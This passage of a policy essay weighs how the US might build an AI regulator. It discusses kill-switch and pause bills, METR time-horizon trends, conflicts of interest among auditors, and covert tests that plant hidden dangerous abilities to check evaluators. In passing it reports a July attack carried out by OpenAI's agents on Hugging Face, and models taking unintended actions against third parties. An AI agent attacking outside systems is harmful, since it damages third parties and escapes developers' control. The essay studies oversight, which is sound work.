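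Relying on an existing agency avoids some of these fights, but the agency may lack the right powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give DHS the power to order that AI systems be slowed down or stopped. The bill requires rules within 90 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and that a company offers to others. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack prompted the bill, but the bill would probably not have covered it, because the attack began in a test of an unreleased model.

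Companies that defied an emergency order under that bill would pay up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies with at least $500 million of annual revenue from the system, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be ruinous for the smallest of them. For a company that earned $50 billion a year, it would take about 15 percent of daily revenue. DHS would need new money for the work, or its older missions could suffer as the Coast Guard's did.

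Established regulators have a clear advantage because many people already depend on their work and would object if their powers weakened. A voluntary audit program has few such defenders, and no law would prevent a company from dropping its outside auditors in 2028.

### How far AI could move while an agency is built

Most of the agencies that formed DHS joined it on 1 March 2003, nearly 18 months after 9/11. Airport security did not change enough in that time to make the plans obsolete, but AI might change that much before a new agency is running.

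METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50 percent success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this horizon doubled about every seven months in 2019–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a shorter doubling time of roughly four months, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months, using an 80 percent success rate.

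If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 21-fold in 17.6 months (4.4 doublings). At seven months per doubling, it grows about sixfold. If officials start drafting rules when the best systems can do one eight-hour day of work, then by the time the agency opens, the systems could do about a month's work at the faster rate, or a little over a week's at the slower one.

This calculation extends the trend well beyond what METR can measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. A time horizon that starts at eight hours reaches that limit after one doubling.

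A longer time horizon also doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's network in ten minutes may be more dangerous than one that spends a month writing accounting software. The example of lengthening horizons shows how much the problem could change while an agency is being built, but not how dangerous it would become.

Some parts of a law would go out of date much faster than others. A list of approved safety tests could be useless after two years, but a right to enter a company's premises or demand its records would still be useful. Hashim and colleagues think timing is the biggest flaw in the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, 26 months after the Hugging Face attack.

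### A pause that ends when the agency is ready

The public usually bears the risk while a new regulator gets started. If an AI agency took two years to hire inspectors, companies could train models without inspection in the meantime. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would put the burden of that delay on developers, who could not train advanced systems until the new department was ready. They could still sell existing products. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", Representative Casar said, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

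How long the pause lasts depends on what "ready" means. Scripps News reports that the department must be "fully staffed" and have written its safety rules before the pause can end. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, it must be "up and running," with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Few agencies fill every post. FEMA missed its staffing targets four years in a row, so a literal reading of "fully staffed" could prolong the pause indefinitely. In practice, some official would have to declare the department ready, under heavy pressure from both sides.

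If the pause cost the leading companies a combined $1 billion a month, ending it a month earlier would be worth ten times CAISI's proposed annual budget to them. They would have good reason to lobby for the department to get money and quick appointments, which would help it. But they would also have reason to press for weak rules, which are quicker to write and easier to satisfy. They might offer to lend the department staff, or push for a certificate of readiness before the new inspectors could find much. TSA met its hiring deadline with screeners who must have been very new, even though no company's business was on hold until it did.

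A fixed end date for the pause would remove the incentive to certify the department too early, but companies could then gain by obstructing its hiring until the date passed. A practical test would be a better condition for ending the pause. An outside body such as GAO could give the department's evaluators ten models, some with hidden dangerous abilities, and end the pause only when the evaluators could reliably identify the dangerous ones. The test's designers would still have to resist pressure to make it easy.

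Someone would also have to enforce the pause before the department had inspectors. The bill's prison terms might deter large companies, whose data centers are hard to hide, but a small modification to an existing model would be much harder to detect.

Opponents of strict rules argue that China would continue developing AI while the United States stopped. Sanders replies that the two countries should negotiate as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. An agreement on AI would need a way to catch cheating, comparable to the ARPA satellites that supported the 1963 nuclear test ban.

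The SAFE AI Act leaves more of the risk with the public. It would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately, while other measures would come later. The FRONTIER Act would grant a similar power for an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. Such a power could stop an attack already under way, but officials might hesitate to use it on a company that seems only careless. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which faces a similar choice, has not designated a company since 2014.

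### Whether AI companies share one another's fate

INPO had influence because an accident at one nuclear utility could put the others out of business. AI companies face some of the same risk. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack that Sanders cited, but the proposed pause would apply to every developer of advanced systems. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all endorsed slower development, which suggests they see some risks as common to the industry.

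Peer pressure should be weaker among so few companies. For a nuclear utility, almost all of the accident risk came from plants it did not run. If five AI developers were equally likely to cause a disaster, 80 percent of the risk each faced would come from the other four. But if one company did half of the riskiest work, it would control half of the industry's risk and might reasonably see little benefit in inspecting the others.

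AI companies can also gain from a rival's accident, because a business that loses confidence in one chatbot can switch to another within days. People in Pennsylvania could not easily switch electricity utilities after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Competition makes AI companies reluctant to let a rival's engineers examine their models, just as oil companies were reluctant to let competitors inspect their operations after Deepwater Horizon.

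The law could link the companies' finances, as the Price-Anderson Act did by making reactor owners share the cost of accidents. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, but that gives each developer a reason to watch only its own models. If Congress made all large developers pay into a fund for victims and raised the payments after each serious incident, each developer would have a financial reason to care about the others' safety.

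Shared fate alone was also not enough. Peach Bottom's managers resisted INPO's warnings until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant. According to Roll Call, Casar said that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". The nuclear industry supports his point, since INPO was never the only safeguard, but INPO's record also shows that an industry body can find problems that the government misses.

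### Whether paid auditors would repeat the old problem

The auditors that AI companies hire under the White House accord will depend on their clients for income, as financial auditors do. This dependence may be a worse problem in AI because there are so few possible clients. A large accounting firm can afford to lose one of its several hundred listed companies, but an AI auditor with three clients could lose a third of its income if one left.

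Before 2002, company auditors at least had common accounting rules. AI auditors have no agreed standards, so a company could look for an auditor whose tests its models are likely to pass. Auditing AI models is also getting harder. Purser told the Associated Press, in the report that WPXI carried, that it is becoming more difficult to understand why the models act as they do.

The PCAOB's inspections of auditors seem to have improved company audits. The FRONTIER Act would take a step toward similar oversight in AI by letting a new under secretary of commerce license the organizations that assess AI companies. An auditor that could lose its license would have more reason to be strict. But if companies could still choose among licensed auditors, they would probably favor the lenient ones. The government could remove that choice by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on the industry.

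Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would instead work inside the companies and test models before the companies' own staff used them. This would cover models like the one in the July attack, and the evaluators would not depend on a client. But they would work every day with people who could offer them much better paid jobs. The KPMG and Lake Charles drilling inspector cases suggest that rules on where evaluators can work next matter as much as rules on where they worked before, and that evaluators should keep their test plans secret from the companies.

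### What to prepare before a warning

The cases support creating a small body with one clear task rather than a new cabinet department. Kelly found that large US agencies tend to be harder to create and can cause confusion when their scope is unclear, while small ones usually have specific mandates. Most agencies start from existing units. CAISI fits this description fairly well, since it already exists and its predecessor tested models together with the British institute. A statute would make CAISI harder for a new administration to abolish.

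The agency should have a task that outsiders can check. Independent testers could use covert tests to check whether it finds specified dangerous abilities before a company uses a model, whereas success at "making AI safe" would be as hard to measure as success at DHS's mission. CAISI could start recording results now to give an evaluator in 2030 a baseline. TSA has no comparable record of how well the screeners before 9/11 performed.

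The body also needs the power to stop a company, or a quick route to an official who has it. Expertise does not guarantee that a regulator will use such a power. In the rankings by Anderson-Samways and colleagues, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was at the 88th percentile for expertise but only the 48th for fines against large companies, while the SEC was at the 73rd for expertise and the 100th for fines. Counting only fines understates the nuclear regulator's enforcement, though, because closing Peach Bottom cost its owner far more than the fine.

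The government will have to pay more than its normal salaries to hire experts at all. A pay exemption for the posts hardest to fill, like NASA's in 1958, would probably cause less conflict than new personnel rules for a whole department, like those DHS attempted.

Officials can prepare for a larger role without creating a larger agency yet. They could draft emergency powers and hold hearings on them. Early hearings helped the people drafting NASA's legislation, while drafting the DHS plan in secret left gaps in it. Officials could also arrange contracts for extra computing capacity, list experts at universities and other agencies who would help in a crisis, and rehearse an AI incident as the UK rehearsed a pandemic in 2025.

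Legislators may still ignore a good plan in a crisis, as Congress did with the Hart-Rudman Commission's smaller design for homeland security. If CAISI already had a legal mandate, trained evaluators and a record of results, Congress could respond to a warning by giving it more money and stronger powers, and would have less reason to merge other agencies into a new one.
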